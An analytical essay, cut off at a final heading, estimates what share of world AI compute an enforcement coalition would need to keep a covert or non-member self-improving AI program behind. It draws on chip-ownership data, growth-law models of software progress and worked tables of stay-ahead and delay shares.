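# How much computing power an enforcement coalition must control to hold back a rival self-improving AI program

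## The question, the parties and the units

AI developers train and run their systems on specialized chips, most of which sit in large data centers. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Researchers have proposed that states could slow advanced AI, or at least police it, by controlling compute. A group of states would monitor AI chips under an agreement and act against anyone who broke it. Such a group is an enforcement coalition, and an AI project outside its control is a rival program. No coalition would hold every chip, so what share of the world's compute would it need to keep a rival from getting far ahead?

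The fullest published attempt at an answer is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary for a podcast, the United States and China make a verified deal and eventually bring in every country that has a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain.

### Why proposals count chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and people to combine them. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so copying them costs almost nothing, and whoever gives away a copy still has the original. To keep a training method from a rival, a state would have to stop everyone who knew it from passing it on.

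Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to control. Inspectors can detect them, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. An owner can stop others from using them. Their processing power is easy to measure. A handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

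The AI chip supply chain has stayed narrow. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of total compute. Rodriguez and Cox put about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute in large data centers that countries could declare to one another. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project thinks governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both figures come from other people's summaries of Plan A, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes the Plan A team's own modeling of hidden projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

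Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware erode compute controls, that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and that controls give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

### The comparison with fissile material

People who work on this often compare AI chips to enriched uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. Both are expensive physical inputs that only a few facilities can make, while the knowledge of how to use them spreads. Inspectors can't police knowledge of physics or algorithms, so they count nuclear material and would count chips.

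The comparison with nuclear material fails first because compute has no stable threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Those amounts are fairly stable because they depend on physics. The compute required for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so a stockpile of chips that is too small to be dangerous one year may be sufficient a few years later.

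The comparison with uranium also fails because chips need no conversion before they can be put to dangerous use. Ordinary reactor fuel contains about 5 percent uranium-235 or less, far too little for a bomb, so a state must enrich it further, and inspectors can look for that step. A data center can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments on a more dangerous model in the afternoon. A count of chips therefore sets an upper limit on what a rival could be doing but gives very little information about its actual activity.

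Distance is also less of a barrier to using chips than to enriching uranium, because a company in one country can rent chips in another and use them over the internet. A finished model, unlike a bomb, is a file that its owner or a thief can copy and run wherever there are enough chips.

### Units and denominators

A compute stock is the quantity of AI chips that someone holds at a given date, weighted by how powerful the chips are. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculates it this way:

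H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure.

This is a rating on paper, and the choice of unit changes the results. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute rose only 2.6-fold. The difference matters here because a program that relies on AI researchers has to run a great many agents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 percent when measured in gigawatts of power, roughly double its share in H100e, evidently because Chinese-owned chips do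 less work per watt.

Research compute is the part of a stock that goes into developing better AI rather than serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training and half to serving users. That implies roughly 870,000 H100e of research compute.

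A compute share is one party's compute divided by a total, and leaving the total unstated causes much confusion. A rival program with 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025 could be compared with several totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI compute sold by that date at about 20 million H100e, of which perhaps 16 million was running, if chips take three months to install. The five developers in the users database had about 6.1 million H100e in total. Their research compute was about 3.1 million if they all split their compute as OpenAI did, which is a guess.

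| What the rival's 100,000 H100e is divided by | Size at end of 2025 (H100e) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million | 0.5% |
| AI chips in operation | 16 million | 0.6% |
| Research compute of the five developers | 3.1 million | 3% |
| Chips that Chinese companies legally own | 1 million | 10% |
| OpenAI's research compute | 0.87 million | 11% |

A covert project has no customers and could put nearly all of its chips into research, so the rows on research compute are the fairer comparison. They also show the smallest advantage for the coalition. A coalition with 99.5 percent of the world's chips has 199 times as many as the rival, but the advantage is about 30 to 1 if only the five developers' research compute competes with the rival. In an emergency, the coalition could move chips from customers to research, though everyone who relies on those chips would be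 worse off.

### Who holds AI compute now

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 large systems. The United States had about 75 percent of these systems' total performance and China 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. They also caution that a machine's location is not enough to tell who uses it. The Chinese figures are probably the least reliable, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) working with Epoch's data on such systems treat them as lower bounds.

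Newer estimates follow the chips instead of the buildings. In October 2026 Epoch published shares that it had worked out from customs records and domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by simple count. (The report wrongly places Epoch at the University of Washington, so its extra figures deserve some caution.)

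Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of a world total of 20 million, which ChinaTalk rounds down to an eighth. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also counts rented and smuggled capacity and comes to 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через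 облака*, a Russian trade report.

So China's share is 5 percent by what its companies own, 10 percent by what is on its territory, or 14 percent by what its companies can access. The territorial figure is probably the most useful for enforcement, because American authorities could cut off rented capacity in American data centers, but chips inside China stay there whatever a coalition decides.

The United States alone has about 72 percent of the compute, according to the same Epoch figures, and adding China to the agreement brings the total to about 82 percent. To get to 95 or 99 percent, a coalition would have to cover most of the chips everywhere else too. American companies own some of those chips, however, and Washington could reach them through their owners.

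### Three rivals

A covert project runs on chips that the coalition does not know about. Its size is the main uncertainty, and is limited to what can escape sales records, inspectors and searches for large power users. If the 98.5 percent estimate is about right, the project starts with a small stock of chips and can't easily buy more without exposing itself.

A non-member that develops AI openly presents nearly the opposite problem. The coalition knows roughly how much compute the country has but can't inspect or limit it without coercion. The important quantity is then the number of chips the country can make or import. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If that is right, and China were outside the agreement and cut off from foreign suppliers, its compute would keep growing but would shrink each year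 relative to the coalition's.

A member that breaks the agreement complicates the calculation, because its chips count toward the coalition's share until it defects. Suppose a coalition that includes China controls 99 percent of the world's compute, and China, which holds 10 percent, expels the inspectors. The coalition's share falls to 89 percent without anyone hiding or manufacturing a chip. How bad this is depends on how the agreement divides compute between its members (Plan A eventually divides it between countries) and on breakout time, the time from the start of a violation until the violator reaches the dangerous capability.

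### What self-improvement means here

In an ordinary AI program, researchers think of better ways to train models, write the code, test it and keep what works. A program improves itself to the extent that its AI systems take over this work. Each new model is then a better researcher than the last, so the next improvement comes sooner. The experiments and the AI researchers both run on chips, so more compute makes research faster, though less than proportionally. On one common assumption, ten times the compute makes research about five times as fast.

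If the loop is strong enough, better software alone could raise capability very quickly on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion, and it is why a hidden stock of a percent or so is worth worrying about. Without such a loop, a rival with so few chips would mostly be slow.

### Staying ahead and buying time

"The share needed" can mean two quantities. One is the stay-ahead share, which is the share of compute that the coalition needs to keep its own AI more capable than the rival's. It depends on the ratio between their stocks. If the coalition has 99 percent and the rival 1 percent, the ratio is still 99 to 1 after both stocks triple. Rodriguez and Cox are writing about staying ahead when they report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Their claim assumes that the coalition keeps developing AI. If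 it stops, its 99 percent won't keep it ahead, and a rival that continues with a few chips will eventually pass it.

The delay share has a different purpose, which is to keep anyone from reaching some capability before a chosen date, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. It is the share of compute the coalition must control so that the rest is too little to reach that capability in time. Only the absolute amount of compute left to the rival matters, regardless of the coalition's own progress.

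To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the dangerous capability takes a rival a million H100e-years of research, meaning a million H100e running for one year or half a million for two. Suppose also that algorithms don't improve and research speed is proportional to compute. If the world stock is 20 million H100e and the rival holds the 1 percent outside the coalition's control, it has 200,000 H100e and needs five years. If the world stock triples and the shares stay the same, the rival has 600,000 H100e and needs 20 months. To restore the five years, the coalition would have to raise its share from 99 percent to about 99.7 percent.

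Tripling is also a realistic case. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the coalition in the example would lose two thirds of its delay in eleven months, even if its 99 percent share and its lead over the rival in chips did not change.

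## How compute turns into research speed

In the million-H100e-years example, research speed was proportional to compute. The real gain is less than proportional, so a rival with a tenth of the chips keeps more than a tenth of the speed. How much more depends on how the chips are used in AI research.

### Workers and experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training some models with it and comparing them with models trained the old way. These trial runs seem to take up most of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

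While humans do the thinking, a shortage of chips slows only the experiments. For AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier AI Futures Project publication, the forecasters asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025) report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the researchers expected to be about 40 percent slower. If that guess is right, a lab that lost nine tenths of its chips would keep about 60 percent of its research speed.

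A fully automated program with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth of the experiments and a tenth as many AI workers, so a chip shortage slows it much more than it would slow a program staffed by humans.

Automation will probably be partial for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which need humans. The tasks are complements, so extra work on some is a poor substitute for missing work on others. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research work and reduces the number of tasks that need a human. A rival with few chips and many good scientists would be in its strongest position while many tasks still need humans. The model omits experiments by design, so it can't show when a shortage of them would become the main constraint.

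### The growth law

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, describe progress under full automation with equations from the economics of innovation. Let S be the level of a program's software. S doubles when the program can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or when its AI researchers improve by an amount that is worth as much. Labor L and experiment compute E combine into research effort:

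research effort = L^α × E^(1−α)

The number α is the weight of labor. If it is 0.5, then 1 percent more labor raises research effort by half a percent. Effort in turn improves the software:

dS/dt = constant × (research effort)^λ × S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is the rate at which S rises. The exponent λ is below 1 because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their useful work, since they duplicate some of each other's results and sometimes have to wait for each other. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

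Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed, since they are interested in a single developer. Comparing a large program with a small one takes one more step. Let a program's total research compute be C, and suppose that every program divides it between AI workers and experiments in the same proportions. Experiment compute is then proportional to C. AI labor is proportional to S × C, because better software gets more work out of each chip. Put both into the first equation and research effort is proportional to C × S^α. The second equation becomes

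dS/dt = k × C^a × S^φ

with a = λ and φ = 1 − β + λα, while k collects all the constants. The speed exponent a shows how much more compute speeds up research. The exponent φ shows the effect of past progress on further progress. If φ is above 1, the growth rate of the software rises as the software improves. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

To find how long a program takes to get from a level S₀ to a level S₁, hold C constant and solve for time:

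T = C^(−a) × (1/k) × ∫ S^(−φ) dS, with the integral running from S₀ to S₁

The integral depends on the program's starting and target software levels and on φ, but not on compute. The time is therefore proportional to C^(−a), whether progress is accelerating or slowing down. With a = 0.7, a rival that starts at the same software level as a bigger program but has a tenth of its compute takes five times as long to reach each later level.

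In this model, a small stock of chips delays a self-improving program by a fixed multiple but doesn't stop it, even in the explosive case. When φ is above 1, the model has S reach infinity in a finite time, and a program with fewer chips gets there later. Real software must have a limit, though, which Davidson and Houlden guess is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated systems.

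Holding C constant is fairly realistic for a covert project. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, and the money pays for more chips and data, which make the AI more capable still. A hidden program with no customers would get little out of this loop, so the coalition's developers are in a better position.

### Estimates of the speed exponent

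According to a critic's account of Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make research five times faster during an intelligence explosion. This implies that research speed grows as compute to the power of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is almost exactly 5. The critic does not show how the estimate was derived.

Davidson and Houlden's values, which they use for a different purpose, give a rough check on the project's exponent of 0.7. Their median for λ is 0.6, which would make a = 0.6 in the growth law above. Elsewhere in the paper, they apply the penalty for parallel work only to labor and count experiments in full. With α = 0.5, the exponent is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8. The project's value is halfway between these two.

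| Speed exponent | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Slowdown with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 40 times |
| 1 (proportional) | 10 times | 100 times |

The choice between an exponent of 0.6 and 0.8 makes a moderate difference to the slowdown at a tenth of the compute, but changes it by a factor of 2.5 at a hundredth. A coalition that controls nearly all chips would be relying on the slowdown at these very low compute levels.

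The evidence for any of these values is thin. Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork and subjective judgement heavily influence their results, and nobody has been able to compare two automated programs that differ a hundredfold in chips. The interviews for AI 2027 can't be used to estimate a for an automated program. They would give a much lower value, about 0.2, but the researchers interviewed were imagining a cut in their experiments with the same number of human colleagues, and an automated program that loses chips also loses workers.

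### Can AI labor replace scarce experiments?

The equations above assume that a program can offset each 1% loss of experiments with a fixed percentage increase in thinking. Some researchers doubt that this is possible. They argue that ideas eventually have to be tested on chips, and the number of chips is fixed however many AI workers a program has.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a firm can replace labor with compute, or compute with labor. It is the percentage by which a firm that minimizes its costs would raise its ratio of compute to labor if labor became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Substitution is easy when σ is high, but when σ is near zero the firm needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a trucking company needs drivers and trucks.

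How much extra labor speeds up research depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Suppose a lab gives labor and compute equal weight, keeps its compute fixed and increases its labor a hundredfold. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, the value Davidson and Houlden assume, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, however much labor the lab adds.

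Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to a software intelligence explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. When σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if the returns to research effort are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and an explosion requires that proportional improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI help.

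They also try to measure σ. Their data consist of 27 observations, each of one firm in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimate headcount, wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. They then look at how the ratio of compute to employees changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

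The result is σ = 2.58, so labor and compute look like good substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu worry that raw compute is the wrong measure, because models keep getting bigger and a useful experiment may have to be close in size to the newest ones. When they instead count the near-frontier experiments a lab can run, the estimate falls to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

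The estimates are so far apart because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and labs bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute can substitute for people. Over the same years, the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, but labs kept paying for the experiments, as a firm does when it has no substitute.

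The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute for most firms and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The regression relies on changes over time, so a wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. But when sources disagree this much about the ratio, it is hard to be confident that it stayed constant at all four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomize how much labor and compute teams get, or at least ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,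 or both.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, as in Davidson and Houlden's, the value of σ doesn't change the ratio between the research speeds of an enforcement coalition and a rival with the same level of software. Both models have constant returns to scale, so halving both labor and experiments halves research effort. An automated rival with a tenth of the coalition's chips has a tenth of both, so it puts in a tenth of the effort whether σ is 0.1 or 10. The value of σ does determine whether either program accelerates. If σ is low, both programs take much longer, but the rival still takes the same multiple of the coalition's time. This helps a coalition that wants to delay its rival by years, but doesn't widen its relative lead.

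Human researchers are an exception, since a state can employ them without chips. A rival with thousands of good scientists could partly make up for its small chip stock if σ is high, but if σ is low, the scientists would mostly be waiting for experiments to finish.

### Could too few chips stop a rival altogether?

The growth law implies that any stock of chips will do, given enough time. It may break down for very small programs because some algorithmic improvements only work on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and others which found that progress to date has favored large training runs. To show what that could mean, they give an extreme example:

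capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, when capability levels off at T squared. A rival with a tenth of the training compute would have a ceiling a hundred times lower on this scale, and more research time would not raise it.

Cunningham and colleagues are not convinced that the real ceiling is so hard. Developers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they were doing huge training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most from a few chips, but a program limited to a few chips would have a strong reason to. It would be risky for a coalition to count on a ceiling that may appear only because nobody with a small cluster has searched seriously.

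### Time that chips can't shorten

Some research steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips a lab has. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, ten experiments take ten weeks. With more chips, the lab can run other experiments at the same time, but it can't shorten this sequence. The exponent already accounts for part of this delay, since waiting for other work to finish is one reason parallel work is inefficient. It doesn't account for a strict minimum time that no amount of compute can reduce.

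The simplest way to include a minimum is to add it to the time that depends on compute:

T = waiting time + (chip-limited time) × C^(−a)

with C measured relative to some reference program. Suppose that program needs 52 weeks to reach a certain capability, and 10 of those are unavoidable waiting. With a = 0.7 and ten times the compute, the remaining 42 weeks shrink to about 8, so the total is 18 weeks. Research is 2.8 times as fast instead of five times. With unlimited compute it would still take 10 weeks.

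If a rival has a tenth of the reference program's compute, the 42 weeks of work that depend on compute stretch to 210. Adding the 10 weeks of waiting brings the total to about 220 weeks, 4.2 times as long as the reference program. Waiting therefore adds proportionally little to the rival's time, but it puts a hard limit on how fast a coalition with abundant chips can go. Even a very large chip stock is unlikely to compress a year of progress into a day, as the growth law alone would allow.

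It is unclear how much of AI research is unavoidable waiting. Some skeptics argue that much of it is, because today's systems acquire deep new skills mainly through retraining. An AI that does research may write code a hundred times faster than a person, but work that it hasn't learned to do may still have to wait until its successor is trained. But retraining goes faster with more chips or more efficient algorithms. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use part of their software gains to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusions held up.

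If anything, a rival's chip shortage slows training runs more than any other part of the work. Researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so having a tenth as many slows their work less than tenfold. But a training run of a given size is mostly a fixed amount of arithmetic, so with a tenth of the chips it takes about ten times as long.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Whether a self-improving program speeds up or slows down depends on φ. Davidson and Houlden use a closely related number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research input to date doubles. In terms of the growth law, r = λα/β, and r is above 1 exactly when φ is.

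They start from an Epoch AI study of image-recognition software, which suggests r = 1.4. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger clusters on which to find easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened somewhat by 2030. They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible. What matters is whether r is above or below 1, and each of these adjustments is large enough to affect that.

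Davidson and Houlden then simulate a developer whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute stays fixed. Software progress is at first 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This range draws on several methods, including a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers imply a factor of about 10, and the simple economic model, which gives 15. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress (roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

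All this concerns AI that can do the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is with the AI that developers have had so far. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without more people or chips, multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

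They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the last quantity at about 6.5 from how scores have risen with training compute. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

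The best available estimate is that engineers become about 9 percent more productive with each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, or an r of about 0.6 on Davidson and Houlden's scale.

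Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that labor is only part of research. METR, which tests AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures would give 2 to 4 percent a point instead.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One study that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent instead of 15, so 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than before but algorithms aren't improving much faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold goes back up.

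An average since early 2025 also hides an upward trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research.

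The most direct experiment suggests instead that extra compute soon stops helping much. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human volunteers had long been competing to train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first. After a few thousand dollars per run, they found almost no more, while people kept making progress at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is only suggestive. If it is typical, agents like these give a rival a quick gain on a small number of chips, and a coalition that runs a thousand times as many agents gains little more.

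Which abilities improve may also matter. AI helps most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making existing code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress could therefore surge and then stall once only other kinds of problems remain, or that coding and mathematics could advance faster than other abilities. A rival could then improve its own software rapidly and still be some way from whatever capability worries the coalition.

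The more dangerous case is a rival that obtains AI able to automate research completely, for example by stealing it. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that, with a frontier developer's full research compute, software would progress at eight times its recent pace. With a tenth of that compute and a = 0.7, the rival would start at about 1.6 times the recent pace. With a hundredth, it would start at about a third of the recent pace, or between a fifth (a = 0.8) and a half (a = 0.6).

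## Calculating the share the coalition needs

An agreement to slow AI down also holds back its own members, so the share of chips they need depends on how much of their potential speed they give up. With a speed exponent of 0.7, a rival that has a hundredth of the coalition's chips works at about a twenty-fifth of the coalition's full speed. If the coalition has slowed itself to a fiftieth of its full speed, the rival works about twice as fast as the coalition does.

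### Staying ahead

Write C_c for the coalition's research compute and C_r for the rival's, and suppose that both start with the same software and know the same algorithms. The coalition moves at a fraction p of the speed its chips would allow, perhaps because its developers have to pass safety tests before each step. Under the growth law, the coalition's software improves at the rate p × k × C_c^a × S^φ and the rival's at k × C_r^a × S^φ. When the two are level, k and S^φ are the same for both and cancel out. The coalition stays ahead if

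p × C_c^a > C_r^a, which means C_c ÷ C_r > p^(−1/a)

As a share of the two parties' combined research compute, the coalition needs more than

stay-ahead share = 1 ÷ (1 + p^(1/a))

The exponent φ has dropped out, so the required share is the same whether software progress is speeding up or slowing down.

| Coalition's speed, as a fraction of what its chips allow | a = 1 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
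| Full speed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 67% | 73% | 80% |
| A fifth | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| A tenth | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| A hundredth | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

These are illustrations, and the exponent of 0.5 is lower than the rough estimates of 0.6 to 0.8. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact exponent. A coalition that races needs only a bare majority, while one that moves at a tenth of that speed needs between 91 and 99 percent.

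The table can also be used in reverse, to find the slowest speed at which a coalition of a given size stays ahead. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. If a single rival somehow gathered all the rest, and both sides put the same fraction of their chips into research, the United States could stay ahead at just over half speed (with a = 0.7). Adding China would raise the coalition's share to 82 percent and lower the minimum speed to about a third of full speed. With a 99 percent share, the minimum would be about a twenty-fifth of full speed.

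These shares count only compute used for research. If the coalition uses half of its chips to serve customers while a covert project uses all of its chips for research, the required ratio of chips doubles. At a tenth of full speed and a = 0.7, the ratio rises from 27:1 to 54:1, and the coalition's required share of chips rises from 96 to 98 percent.

A coalition could also slow itself down by moving chips out of research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests something like this for the United States in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI companies now use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. He would have the government require them to use 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research, and he guesses that this would slow progress by 25 or 50 percent. For a cut from 50 to 20 percent, the power law with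 a = 0.7 gives a slowdown of 47 percent.

For this kind of slowdown, the required share doesn't depend on *a*. The coalition uses a fifth of its chips for research, so it needs more than five times as many chips as a rival that uses all of its chips for research, which is more than 83 percent of the total.

### What a head start is worth

The coalition probably won't start level with its rival. To include a head start, measure software by the time that the coalition would take to develop it at full speed, with its research compute held constant. On this scale, the coalition gains p years of progress per calendar year. The rival gains q = (C_r ÷ C_c)^a. Both rates are constant, whatever φ is. If the coalition begins H years ahead, the rival catches up after

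H ÷ (q − p) years

and never does if q is less than or equal to p.

With a = 0.7, a coalition that moves at a tenth of its full speed needs 96 percent of research compute to stay ahead for good. If it has 90 percent, the rival will eventually pass it, but q is about 0.21, so a head start of one year of full-speed work lasts nearly nine calendar years. If it has 95 percent, the same head start lasts about 37 years. A head start can therefore make up for a share that is slightly too small, at least for as long as most agreements are likely to survive.

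If the coalition stops developing AI, p is zero, and the same one-year head start lasts about five years if the coalition controls 90 percent of the compute and 25 years if it controls 99 percent.

### Buying a fixed delay

To calculate the delay share, start from a reference program with a known amount of research compute, C_ref, and an estimate of how long it would take to reach the dangerous capability, T_ref. A rival with the same starting software takes

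T_ref × (C_ref ÷ C_r)^a

To make this at least D years, the coalition has to hold the rival's research compute to

C_r ≤ C_ref × (T_ref ÷ D)^(1/a)

If the reference program would take one year, the limits are as follows.

| Required delay | a = 1 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% of the reference program's research compute | 37% | 25% |
| 5 years | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 years | 10% | 3.7% | 1% |
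| 20 years | 5% | 1.4% | 0.25% |

These percentages are fractions of one program's chips at one date, not market shares. If the reference program has a million H100e of research compute and a = 0.7, a ten-year delay means leaving the rival no more than about 37,000 H100e. To keep the rival to that limit, the coalition would have to control 99.8 percent of the world's compute if the total were 20 million H100e, and 99.98 percent if it were 200 million. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, similarly argues that as the world builds more chips, inspectors have to account for a larger percentage of the total to rule out a given amount of rogue compute.

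An agreement that aims at delay would therefore more naturally limit an amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of arithmetic operations in each AI training run and track chips to verify compliance. A rival could still do a great deal of research in small runs under such a cap. The proposal also restricts dangerous research.

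A limit meant to delay the capability itself must also apply to the coalition's own developers. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A favors a variant that lets algorithms keep improving but heavily restricts the supply of compute, and thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. With a = 0.7 and a reference time of one year, the formula would require limiting every research program to 2 percent of the reference program's compute for 15 years, or 0.8 percent for 30. Either the restrictions would have to be very severe, or the dangerous capability would have to be more than a year away when they began.

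The reference time matters as much as the exponent. If a leading developer is three months from the dangerous capability instead of a year, a ten-year delay requires a slowdown of 40 times, and with a = 0.7 the rival's limit falls from 3.7 percent of the developer's compute to 0.5 percent. If the developer is three years away, the limit is about 18 percent, and nobody knows which of these three times is closest to the truth.

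Kokotajlo argues that covert projects don't make an agreement pointless. Anyone who believes that a tiny hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, he says, should also believe that the main projects, with so many more chips, could do it in a few months. He is right that a worse covert threat also makes it worse to have no agreement, because the power law links the two times. But this doesn't make the agreement last any longer. If takeoff is that fast, the coalition gains only two years, which is too short for a plan that needs ten.

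### Plan A's covert project

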